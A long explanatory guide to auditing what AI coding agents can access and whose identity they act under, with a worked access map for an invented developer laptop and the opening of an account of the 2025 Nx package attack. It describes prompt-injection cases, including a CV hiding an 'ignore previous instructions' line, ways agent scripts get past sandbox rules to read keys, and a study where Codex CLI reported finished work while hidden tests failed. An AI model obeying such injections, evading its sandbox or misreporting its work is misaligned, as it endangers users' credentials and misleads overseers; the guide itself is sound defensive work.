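# Auditing what an AI agent can access and whose identity it uses

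## Agents, identities and permissions: the terms an audit needs

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or the programming interface of an online service. People use agents to write software, sort email, fill in forms and look after servers. The model itself only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to action. The surrounding program gives the model a list of tools, the model writes a structured request to use one, and the program executes the request and returns the result, which may influence the model's next choice. The agent can therefore do only what the surrounding program can do, whatever the user asked for. An access audit tries to establish what the agent can reach and whose name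 appears in the records when it acts.

### What an agent takes over from its user

Suppose that Ruth, an accountant, starts an agent on her work laptop. The operating system creates a process (a running program) and attaches Ruth's account to it. When the process tries to open a file, the operating system compares that account with the file's permissions. For most files on an ordinary desktop computer, this is the only check, and it doesn't depend on which of Ruth's programs is opening the file. The agent can therefore open the spreadsheet she wants corrected, as well as her payslips, her browser's stored data and the files in which other programs keep their passwords and keys. Any program the agent starts also runs under Ruth's account.

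The agent can also use Ruth's saved logins. If she once told a command-line tool to remember her login for the company's file storage, the agent can run that tool without reading the password, and the storage service will treat the request as hers. The agent's network traffic also comes from Ruth's laptop, so an internal server that accepts connections from the laptop will accept the agent's.

An agent runs as the user when its process and logins are the user's own, so other systems cannot tell the two apart. Isolation is a boundary, enforced outside the model, that limits the files, processes and network an agent can reach. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's commands run.

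Saltzer and Schroeder described this design in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, for machines that many people shared. After a user logs in, the system labels all of that user's computations with one identifier, identifying whoever is accountable for them. This worked tolerably well while programs did more or less what their users told them to. With an agent, the label also covers choices that the user didn't make and may not know about.

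### Identity, credentials and scope

An identity is the account under which a system carries out and records an action. Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorization determines what that party may do, so a party can be authenticated but not authorized for a particular action. In Ruth's office, her entry in the staff directory is an identity. A guard authenticates her by comparing her face with the photograph on her badge, then checks her authorization by looking up whether she may enter the server room.

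Surapani and colleagues distinguish these terms because each check fails in a different way. Proving that a request came from a particular agent does not prove that the agent is allowed to take that action for that person. When the model chooses a tool, another part of the system still has to decide whether to allow the call. NIST, the US standards agency, has said that many of the identity problems now appearing with agents have existed in identity systems for decades.

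Authorization has two mechanisms, which Saltzer and Schroeder compared to a list and a ticket. A shop clerk uses a list when checking whether a customer is approved for credit. A key is a ticket, because the lock opens for anyone who holds it. File permissions on Ruth's laptop work as lists, while online services mostly grant access to programs that hold the right ticket.

The program presents a credential, which is a password, key, token or logged-in session that lets its holder act as an identity. A token is a string of characters that a service issues, often after a login, and that the program then sends with each request in place of the password. Some tokens last an hour, and others last until someone cancels them. Possession of a plain, long-lived key is enough to gain access, as Surapani and colleagues note, and the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from one that an attacker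 has taken over. Saltzer and Schroeder had already recognized that this weakens accountability, because a guard who only inspects tickets does not know how the holder got one.

The scope of a credential is the set of operations and resources it permits. OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program into an online account without giving it the user's password, expresses permissions as named scopes, such as `files.read` or `email.send`. These names are coarse. According to Surapani and colleagues, a scope such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient or the task. If Ruth approves it so that an agent can send one invoice, the agent can send any message to anybody while the token works.

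### Whose name goes in the record

There are three basic arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by what a service logs when Ruth's agent deletes invoice 311.

If the agent acts as Ruth, the log entry reads "Ruth deleted invoice 311". This is called impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, describes it as common practice. Services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own. If the deletion was a mistake, neither Ruth nor her employer can tell from that log whether Ruth or the agent deleted the invoice. The service also has no basis for refusing the agent anything it would allow Ruth.

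Under delegation, the agent acts for Ruth with limited rights, and the log entry reads "invoice-agent, on behalf of Ruth, deleted invoice 311". The credential identifies both Ruth and the agent, for example by naming the agent in a separate field of the token. The service can then let Ruth delete invoices but let her agent only read them.

In the third arrangement, the agent has its own account, with its own credentials and permissions, and the log entry reads "invoice-agent deleted invoice 311". An administrator can suspend that account without locking Ruth out of hers. This arrangement suits an agent that works overnight or serves a whole department. However, an administrator can give the account more access than any one of its users has, so a clerk who may not open the salary file could ask the agent what is in it. South therefore recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with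 those of the people who will see its output. The log also omits the person who made the request unless somebody records that separately.

One agent can move between these arrangements, working under its own account at night and on a user's behalf during the day. The literature does not always divide the cases in the same way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways an agent can receive authority, either delegated by the user or issued to the agent's own managed identity. It counts an agent that holds one of the user's own broad access tokens as delegated, though in many systems this amounts to impersonation. Product documentation that uses the word "delegated" may therefore be describing impersonation, so an auditor should still look at a log entry.

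### Least privilege

Least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, is the standard answer to how much any program, including an agent, should be able to do. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the harm from accidents and errors, since a program that goes wrong can damage only what it can reach. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to investigate, because if few programs hold the misused privilege, there are few to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder also noticed that one person may need more than one identity. For example, someone responsible for valuable data may prefer to log in for unrelated work under an identity that has no access to the data.

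Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent that a user has told to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a service where software teams store code and discuss faults in numbered "issues". Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would block everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that rule before the user typed the task. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right set of permissions changes.

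### The confused deputy

Reducing a program's privileges does not help much if the program needs a dangerous one for its ordinary work. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true story" set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company's staff had also altered the compiler to write statistics on how customers used the programming language to a file called STAT in the same directory. Customers were not meant to write in that directory, so the staff gave the compiler a special licence to write files there. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer who had come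 across that name gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write only into SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX. A check for the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody later added the licence.

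Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who had started it and the licence, and could not state which one a given request relied on. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a capability for BILL, and would not have had one. "Confused deputy" is now the general term for a program that has more authority than the party instructing it and is led by that party to use that authority on the party's behalf.

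### Injected instructions and honest mistakes

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It puts the agent in the compiler's position. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases have a comparable weakness, but programmers can fix it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. They can't do this with a language model, which receives the instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy"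 and thinks there may never be a complete fix. Nor can an agent ignore everything in the material, because some of it should change what the agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising issue 7745, finds that it depends on another issue, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

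An agent can do the same kinds of damage without an attacker. A person who clicks "Delete" beside a file specifies the operation and the object, whereas an agent usually receives a request in a sentence. Surapani and colleagues observe that a request such as "summarize and send the report" states a goal but not the permitted operations, files or recipients, so the model has to infer them. If Ruth asks an agent to delete last year's drafts and it deletes every file with "draft" in its name, it will also delete a signed contract that nobody renamed. Every deletion passes authentication and authorization because Ruth may delete her own files. A successful trial run is only modest reassurance, because a model can respond differently to the same request another time.

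### Effective authority

What an agent is able to do limits the effect of both an injected instruction and an honest misreading. Parkinson and colleagues define this limit exactly. A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, written as a pair such as (read, payroll file) or (delete, payroll file). A grant is a policy decision that confers one or more permissions, and a credential represents those permissions or enables their use. An agent's effective authority at time $t$ is the set of all operation–resource pairs that it can cause the system to perform at $t$, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to agents and often holds credentials of its own.

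If $A_t$ is this set and $N$ is the set of pairs the task needs, the excess authority is $A_t \setminus N$. Suppose an agent can read, comment on and close issues in 20 projects with 100 issues each, and can do nothing else. Its effective authority is 3 × 20 × 100 = 6,000 pairs. Commenting on issue 7745 requires two of them, reading the issue and commenting on it, so the excess is 5,998. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent only needs to read it, and the excess rises to 5,999 even though nobody has changed a permission. A raw count gives reading a trivial issue the same weight as closing an important one, so it measures breadth but is a poor measure of severity.

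The definition includes whatever the agent "can cause", so a list of permissions granted to the agent is only a starting point for finding $A_t$. Keys stored inside tools, tokens kept by tool servers, and confused deputies all add pairs that are not on that list. Saltzer and Schroeder met the same difficulty when they asked whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. They had to check O'Hara's permissions on the file, whether O'Hara could change those permissions, and whether O'Hara could change the rule about who may change them. If Ruth's agent has no access to the payroll database but can edit a script that runs every night under an account that does, the pair (read, payroll database) belongs in the agent's effective authority. The set also changes during the day. If Ruth logs in to her bank in a browser that the agent can control, the set includes her bank account until the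 session ends.

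## A coding agent on a developer's laptop: mapping its access step by step

An access map lists everything an agent could do from one machine and the name that would be recorded for each action. Making one takes nine steps. The auditor records how the agent starts, finds the identities it uses, and lists its files, credentials, networks and connected services. The auditor then follows the credentials to whatever they open, tests the result, and subtracts the access the task needs.

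In this invented example, Marta, a software developer, wants a coding agent to fix one failing test, a small program that checks whether other code works. She has a copy of the code, which runs an online shop, in a project folder on her laptop. Her team shares the code through a repository, which stores it online and keeps its history. She can access 40 repositories with her login. She can also log in to five servers, and she administers two cloud accounts, through which her employer rents computers and storage. One account is for experiments and the other is for production, the systems that customers use. Her work email is open in a browser, and the laptop downloads packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from a public registry. This example has only one laptop and one agent, whereas a large company would first have to find out which of its machines have agents.

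### Step 1: Record the agent and how it starts

The record begins with the product, its exact version, how the user starts it and the settings in effect at the time. *AuthorityLens* (2026) provides a good example in its audit of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It specifies one revision of the source code, gives the date of access (8 August 2026) and treats three launch configurations separately: "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full Access".

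The agent's exact version matters because an update can change what the same settings allow. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an optional sandbox that filters network traffic using a list of allowed domain names. According to Anthropic, versions before 2.1.284 connected to whatever address an allowed name pointed to, but from that version on, the sandbox refuses a name that points only to local addresses, such as the laptop's own.

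The agent's access also depends on how it starts. A developer can open Claude Code in a terminal or have a script start it through Anthropic's software development kit. Anthropic warns that the kit ignores settings files on disk by default, so a rule that blocks a tool in the terminal may have no effect in the script. The kit also accepts a list of allowed tools, but this list only lets the named tools run without a permission prompt and doesn't block the others. If the list names only the file-reading tool and the script also turns on the mode that bypasses permission checks, the agent can still run commands and edit files.

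A user who starts an agent in several ways needs a map for each. Marta needs only one, because she always starts the agent from her terminal, without a sandbox, and lets it run commands without asking her each time.

### Step 2: Find the account it runs under and the name each service records

Marta's agent runs under her laptop account. The auditor can confirm this by asking the agent to run `whoami`, which prints the account name. The auditor should also check whether that account can gain administrator rights, though an ordinary account is a weak limit. *Permission Denied* (2026), which measures how coding agents handle restrictions, rates each environment on network, files and privilege. One of its settings removes only administrator privilege and leaves network and files open. With that access, Marta's agent couldn't replace the operating system, but it could still read her files and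 send them elsewhere.

The most dependable way to check whose identity the agent uses at each outside service is to have it perform one harmless action there and then read the entry in the service's own log. Developers can easily misread the evidence from Git, the program most of them use to record changes to code, because it labels each change with a name from a settings file where anybody can type any name. A change labelled "invoice-agent" may still have reached the repository through Marta's login, and only the repository service's access log shows that.

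Claude Code's `/status` command shows the profile it uses to sign in to Anthropic. That login gives the program access to the model and does not affect the name that a repository or mail provider records.

In this invented example, the repository service, the five servers, both cloud accounts and the mail provider all record the agent's activity under the name "marta". The package registry needs no login and records only a network address.

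### Step 3: List the files it can read and, separately, the files it can write

Read access and write access need separate lists because reading can expose a secret, while writing can destroy work or cause a command to run later. For example, Marta's terminal executes a startup file every time she opens a window. If the agent adds a command to that file, it will run the next time she opens a window, outside whatever limits apply to the agent.

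Coding agents can usually reach the same files in two ways. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for staff and students, distinguishes the built-in file tools, which work inside the Claude Code process, from shell commands, which start other programs. Permission rules govern the file tools, and the operating system enforces the sandbox on the shell commands. The guide warns that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

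Sandbox defaults differ between products. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Shell commands can then write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but Anthropic points out that they can still read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Codex starts with its sandbox on, which limits writing to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

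The agent's own settings files should be listed separately among the writable files, because a command that can edit them can grant itself permissions or add a program that the agent will later start outside the sandbox. For this reason, the Claude Code sandbox blocks writes to the agent's settings files even in folders where it allows other writes, and Codex makes its own settings folder read-only in its default mode. Marta has neither protection because she isn't using a sandbox.

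Her agent can therefore read and write the project folder, and read and write the rest of her home folder, where the settings are.

### Step 4: List the credentials

Credentials are found in files, environment variables, key stores, command-line logins, browser sessions and connector settings. For each one, the auditor records which account the agent acts as when using it, its scope, its lifetime and how to revoke it. The record should include each secret's name and location but never its value, because anyone who stole a record containing the values could use the credentials.

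**Files.** *Your coding agent has your keys*, an essay on agents that run locally, lists the usual places to find credentials: terminal startup files where developers have typed access keys, SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to a server), cloud credential files, and the `.env` files where projects keep passwords and settings. Old logs and sample data inside the project folder can also hold working credentials, so permission to read "the project" may cover more than the user thinks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) reports that a campaign in July 2026 targeted cloud tokens, package-manager credentials and project environment files.

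**Environment variables.** An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and passes to the programs it launches. If Marta sets a token in her terminal and later launches the agent from that window, the agent has the token, and so does every test it runs. Li et al. note that these variables keep secrets for several services in one place, and that a program can read them without leaving any trace of file access. Claude Code also passes them to hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, and to tool servers on the same machine. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that if a command prints a variable, the value goes into the session's plain-text transcript. Old transcripts therefore belong on the list of files to search.

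**Key stores.** Operating systems offer encrypted storage for passwords, but it may not keep out a program that runs under the same account. On a Mac, Claude Code stores its login tokens in the system's Keychain. On Linux it uses a file that only the user's account can open, according to SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*. That keeps out other users of the machine but not the agent. According to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026), the security firm Silverfort argued in July 2026 that any program on the Mac can silently read the Claude Code entry in the Keychain, and Anthropic replied that this is not a vulnerability. If a command that the agent starts can read the entry, it belongs on the auditor's map whether or not that access counts as a vulnerability.

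The same entry holds a refresh token, a long-lived credential that a program can exchange for new short-lived ones until somebody revokes it. An auditor who looks only at the short-lived token would greatly underestimate how long the access lasts.

**Command-line logins and browser sessions.** People tend to overlook these because they never handed them to the agent. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a blog post from Permit.io, says most teams count the variables they deliberately passed to the agent and forget the command-line tools and browsers that are already logged in. Permit.io sells authorization software, but anyone can verify the point by asking an agent to run a tool that saves its login.

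**Connector settings.** Many agents reach other services through tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% need credentials, 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. A separate survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked.

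Deleting a credential from the laptop doesn't cancel it, because any copy made earlier will still work. Some products do both in one step, such as Claude Code, whose `/logout` command deletes the stored credential and revokes it at Anthropic's end for one kind of sign-in. To cancel her SSH key, Marta would have to remove the matching entry from each of the five servers.

The search of her laptop finds a repository token saved by a command-line tool, the SSH key, a saved cloud login and the browser session for her mail.

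### Step 5: List the network destinations

The auditor needs separate entries for the public internet, services on the laptop and the employer's internal network. Developers often run a database or debugging tool on their own machine without a password because they expect only local programs to connect, but the agent is also a local program. Anthropic warns that if the user allows sandboxed commands on a Mac to make local connections, a command can use a service without a password, such as a debugger, to act outside the sandbox. The auditor therefore needs to check which account each local service runs under and what it can do, just as with a credential.

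"Network restricted" is too vague an entry because products block different things. Claude Code's sandbox allows a connection when an allowed domain name resolves to a private company address. Codex has an optional filter that blocks private addresses by default, even when the name is on the allowed list. A separate switch gives commands network access, and OpenAI explains that if a user turns on only that switch, commands can connect to anything. An auditor should record the state of both the filter and the switch.

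Network access and credentials are more dangerous together than separately. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent with keys in its environment and a connection to internal services. Instructions hidden in a repository's documentation lead the agent to run a command, which inherits the keys and sends them to the attacker in an outgoing request, even though every program involved is working as intended.

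Marta runs no local services, and her employer's internal network consists only of the five servers. That leaves the package registry, which adds one operation, downloading. Her agent can also send data to any website. The record includes this, but the count below does not, because it lets data out rather than giving the agent access to something of Marta's.

### Step 6: List the connected accounts and tools

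The auditor next examines the tool servers, plug-ins and other connections that the user has set up. For each, the auditor records the operations it offers, the account it uses and where its credential is stored, even if the agent never sees that credential.

These additions often lie outside the agent's main limits. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. So do many skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that users install to teach an agent a task. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), many agent programs run skills directly on the user's machine, where the scripts can use the environment variables, credential files and network connection without anyone approving access to specific credentials.

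A tool's own description is weak evidence of what it does. Codex always asks for approval before an action that the tool labels as destructive, so this protection depends on the label being accurate. An auditor can check the permissions of the tool's account instead.

It also helps to mark which connections bring in text written by strangers. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent can access and an attacker can send text to. Many agents can also start helper agents. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that helpers inherit the permissions of the agent that starts them, so a helper needs its own map only if the user gives it different settings.

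Marta has installed no connectors or skills. Her only connected account is the mailbox. The agent can use her browser to read and send messages there.

### Step 7: Follow each credential to what it opens

A credential may open an account that contains another credential, so the auditor has to follow each new one until no more turn up.

Let $D$ be the agent's direct access: the operation–resource pairs that it can bring about with its laptop account and network connection alone. For any set of pairs $X$, let $K(X)$ be the credentials that an agent with the access in $X$ can obtain or use. If $X$ includes reading the file that holds a key, for instance, the key is in $K(X)$. Finally, let $O(k)$ be the set of pairs that credential $k$ opens. The effective authority $A$ is the smallest set for which

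$$D \subseteq A \quad\text{and}\quad O(k) \subseteq A \ \text{ for every } k \in K(A).$$

Without the word "smallest" the definition would be useless, because the set of all conceivable pairs also meets both conditions. The smallest set leaves out everything to which the agent has no route. To find it, the auditor starts with the direct access and adds what the available credentials open, one round at a time:

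$$R_0 = D, \qquad R_{i+1} = R_i \cup \bigcup_{k \in K(R_i)} O(k).$$

Gaining access never makes a credential unreachable, so the set never shrinks from one round to the next. There are finitely many pairs, so eventually a round adds nothing, and the resulting set is $A$. Circular routes don't prevent this. If a server holds a key to a repository and the repository holds a key to the server, each key adds its pairs only once.

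If a login needs both a password and a code from a phone, the auditor treats the two as one credential, which the agent has only if it can get both. If the agent can edit a script that another account will run, the auditor treats the script as a credential for whatever that account is allowed to do.

Marta's direct access comes to five pairs: reading and writing the project folder, reading and writing the rest of the home folder, and downloading packages. The credentials on the laptop open 89 more. They are reading and writing 40 repositories (80), logging in to five servers (5), administering two cloud accounts (2), and reading and sending mail (2). After this first hop the total is

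$$2 + 2 + 80 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 94.$$

An administrator of the production cloud account can look up the passwords stored there, including one that allows reading, writing and deleting in the shop's customer database. This second round adds three pairs, bringing the total to 97, and a third adds none.

The shop's software uses the database under an account called "shop-app". If the agent deleted customer records with that account's password, the deletion would be logged under "shop-app", without Marta's name. An auditor who stopped after the first hop would miss both the agent's access to the database and the change of identity.

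The example is simpler than most real cases. It assumes that the five servers hold no further keys and that nobody can reset Marta's other passwords through her mailbox. It also assumes that none of the repositories controls a pipeline (a set of automatic commands that build and release software) with its own credentials. Keys on servers, password resets and pipeline credentials are all common second hops. An auditor can usually check for them by reading lists of permissions and the names of stored secrets, without opening a secret or logging in to a production system.

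### Step 8: Test the map

So far the map shows declared access, which is the access one would expect from the settings, permission pages and documentation. Tested access is what happens when the agent tries. Li and colleagues compared the two for 25 protection mechanisms in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, choosing cases where the documentation left unclear whether program code enforced a limit or the prompt only stated it. Sixteen behaved as the analysis predicted, seven needed a more exact description, and two that had been judged missing turned out to exist but have gaps. In one experiment, the agent's file tool blocked a write, but the same write succeeded through a shell command because the check was part of the tool and did not apply to the whole process.

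Even the builder of an agent program can't rely on its design alone. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) presents a 30-item checklist for such programs and applies it to one that Joshi built. Eleven items held, 14 did not, and five remained untested. One of the 14 required the places where logins are stored to be hidden from every tool.

Harmless stand-ins are enough for most tests:

- To test reading, the auditor puts a file containing a random string outside the project folder and asks the agent for the string, once through its file tool and once through a shell command. The agent can't guess a random string, so a correct answer proves that it read the file.
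- For writing, the auditor asks the agent to create a file in a given place and then looks for it from outside the agent.
- Dummy credentials show what the agent can pick up. The auditor sets an environment variable with a made-up value in the terminal that Marta normally uses, puts a worthless key beside her real ones, and asks the agent for both.
- For the network, the agent requests a page from a web server that the auditor controls, and the auditor reads the server's log.
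- A dummy key opens nothing, so real accounts need a small real action, such as a message from Marta to herself or a new branch in one repository. Nobody should test deletion in production.

The agent's own account of the result is not evidence. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) studied four coding agents and found 11 steps in which Codex CLI reported that its work was done while hidden tests were failing. The researcher therefore checked every summary against independent records.

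A probe has to run under the same conditions as the agent's own commands. Claude Code lets a user type commands directly into its window, but those usually run outside the sandbox, so a probe typed there doesn't test the agent's access. The user has to ask the agent to run the probe and decline if it offers to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program inside Codex's sandbox, which is convenient for testing the sandbox but doesn't test the agent's connectors. A test can also reveal that a protection never started. If a component that the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, even if the settings file has it switched on.

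A successful attempt proves access, but a failed one needs an explanation. The operating system may have refused it, a permission rule may have blocked it, or the model may have declined. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, hold that a reliable block removes an effect from the agent's effective authority. A refusal by the operating system can meet that standard, but if the model declined, the effect stays on the map because the model may comply when the request is reworded or made on another day.

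Suppose Marta had once added a rule against reading her folder of SSH keys. In the test, the rule blocks the file tool, but a two-line script that the agent writes and runs prints the dummy key. Based on the settings file, the five servers seemed out of reach, but the test shows that they belong on the map of what the agent can access.

### Step 9: Subtract what the task needs

The excess authority is $A \setminus N$, where $N$ is again the set of pairs the task needs. To fix the failing test, the agent has to read and write the project folder (2 pairs), read and write the shop's repository (2) and download packages (1). All five pairs are in $A$, so the excess is $97 - 5 = 92$ pairs, or about 95% of what the agent can do.

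The difficult part is deciding what belongs in $N$. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent fixing a failing test doesn't also get write access to the release pipeline. That works when somebody knows what the task involves. When nobody does, an auditor can remove a permission and see whether the agent still succeeds. *Aletheia* (2026) applies this method to the rules files that repositories supply to coding agents. It blocks an operation that the file requests, leaves the request in place, and checks whether the agent can finish the task. Success has to be defined outside the rules file, because otherwise a file could list uploading a document as part of the job and the upload would count as necessary. One success without the permission is good evidence that the task doesn't need it,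 but one failure is weaker evidence that it does, since agents also fail for other reasons.

Knowing $N$ exactly does not always identify the smallest permission to grant, because services offer permissions in bundles. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the published permission tables of Google and of Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services. To read the basic details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use either of two grants. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and includes writing. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither contains the other, and both are minimal, meaning that no available grant covering only part of either one would be enough. Xu found such ties for roughly 30% to 33% of the Graph tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks built around a single resource.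 Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the figures describe the permission systems, not how often working agents meet the problem. In such cases, the auditor has to record which grant was chosen and why.

### Why 92 is not a severity score

Of the 97 pairs, 80 involve repositories and only one involves administering the production account, but for most employers that one matters more than all 80. An administrator of the production account could shut down the shop, delete its data along with any backups kept in the account, and create new logins for strangers. Damage to a repository is usually easier to repair, because the service keeps old versions and Marta's colleagues have copies.

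Weights help less than one might hope. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, as the basis of a price an agent would pay for extra access. With those weights, the 40 repositories score $40 \times (1 + 3) = 160$ and the production account scores 9, so the repositories would still appear almost 18 times as serious. They do not offer the price as an estimate of loss, and their weights deliberately leave out how confidential the data is.

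Official risk levels can be just as imprecise. Xu describes two Microsoft permissions that are each sufficient for the same task. One gives access to 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and the other to 11, but Microsoft rates both at level 4, its highest risk level. Xu also ranked competing Google grants by four measures of risk, including how many operations and how many writes they allowed. For 28.7% of the pairs, some of the measures disagreed about which grant was riskier.

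The total also depends on how finely the auditor divides resources. Marta's home folder contains thousands of files but counts as one resource, while each repository counts separately. The total is useful for comparing the same laptop before and after a change, if the auditor divides resources the same way both times. Deciding which findings to fix first requires a judgement about harm.

### The finished record

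Salomon and colleagues, who work for the security company Bluebear, argue that an audit should produce a record that stays open until somebody changes the access or formally accepts the risk. They describe a team of three developers whose agents ran without approval prompts and could reach production databases. Two of the agents each deleted a temporary production table that the developers had made and meant to rebuild. The deletions were authorized and did no harm, so the matter would have been closed in an incident log. But nothing in the set-up distinguished temporary tables from critical ones. The case is anonymous and outsiders cannot check it, but it shows why a record should describe what an agent can reach as well as what it has done.

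Their minimum record includes the exposure and its dates, the task that justifies the access, the evidence, an owner, the required change and proof that the change worked. Filled in for the invented laptop, the head of the record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and launch | Coding agent, version 3.2; started from the terminal; no sandbox; no approval prompts |
| Runs as | Marta's own laptop account |
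| Task | Fix one failing test in the shop's code |
| Mapped and tested | 1 December 2026 |
| Finding | 92 of 97 pairs are excess, including administration of production |
| Other notes | The agent can edit its own settings and send data to any website |
| Owner and status | Marta's team lead; open |
| Required to close | Excess access removed or formally accepted; all tests repeated under the same launch conditions |

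The access itself fills a second table. "Needed" gives the number of pairs that the task requires.

| Access | Opened by | Name in the records | How to end it | Evidence | Pairs | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder: read, write | Laptop account | marta | Change the agent's account or add a sandbox | Marker files | 2 | 2 |
| Rest of home folder: read, write | Laptop account | marta | Change the agent's account or add a sandbox | Marker files; the rule on the key folder fails for scripts | 2 | 0 |
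| 40 repositories: read, write | Token from a command-line login; no expiry | marta | Revoke the token at the repository service | New branch in one repository; token's scope for the rest | 80 | 2 |
| 5 servers: log in | SSH key; no expiry | marta | Remove the key's entry from each server | Dummy key readable; server account lists | 5 | 0 |
| 2 cloud accounts: administer | Saved cloud login; renews itself | marta | Revoke the login at the cloud provider | Permission pages only | 2 | 0 |
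| Mailbox: read, send | Browser session; 30 days | marta | Sign out of all sessions | Message to herself | 2 | 0 |
| Package registry: download | Network connection | Network address only | Block the address | Download of one package | 1 | 1 |
| Production database: read, write, delete | Password in the production cloud account; no expiry | shop-app | Change the password | Permission pages only | 3 | 0 |
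| **Total** | | | | | **97** | **5** |

The evidence column shows whether access was tested or only declared. Nobody tested the cloud and database permissions, for good reason, so those rows are based on the permission pages.

### What the map misses, and when to repeat it

An access map leaves out any credential the auditor doesn't find. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes tests in which each agent ran in a container, under an account with few privileges, and could connect only to its maker's service and a local stand-in. Even so, the test program had left keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment, and in one run an agent listed its environment and printed all four. A map based only on the container's file and network limits would have missed those keys. An auditor can reduce the risk by searching from inside the agent's process as well as checking a list of the usual places.

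Agents also find or create access while they work. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that effective authority is hard to list when an agent discovers tools and credentials, calls services that call other services, or changes its environment during the task. For example, a map made before the task starts won't include a password the agent finds in a log file halfway through.

Access also tends to build up through ordinary use. When a command in Claude Code's sandbox tries to contact a new host, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and the host stays allowed in future sessions. Marta might do that in a few seconds and forget about it the same day. *Lingering Authority* (2026) deals with a shorter version of the same problem, in which an agent gets access to a file for one stage of a task and keeps it after that stage ends. A single map of the whole task would list the file as needed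 without showing that it was needed for only ten minutes.

The audit therefore needs repeating whenever one of its inputs changes. A new version of the agent, a different way of starting it, a new login, connector or skill, or a change in the user's job can add pairs. The audit also needs repeating after a change meant to reduce access, with the same tests and launch conditions, because an edited settings file shows only what somebody intended. Repeating it on a schedule, perhaps every three months, will catch changes that people made without noticing. If time is short, the most useful part to repeat is searching for credentials and tracing what they open, because a single new key can add an entire account to the map.

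## The Nx package attack of August 2025: what thieves found on developers' machines

The access on Marta's map belongs to her account, so every other program running under it has the same access. In August 2025, thieves exploited this on more than a thousand developers' machines through malicious versions of Nx, a build tool that assembles and tests large software projects. Nx had about 6 million installs a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack. The malware collected keys and tokens with ordinary code. It also started AI agents it found on the machines to look for more.

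### Four hours online

The Nx team publishes its packages through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, and keeps its code on GitHub, an online repository service. Publishing required a token, and OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reproduces the maintainers' timeline of how attackers stole it.

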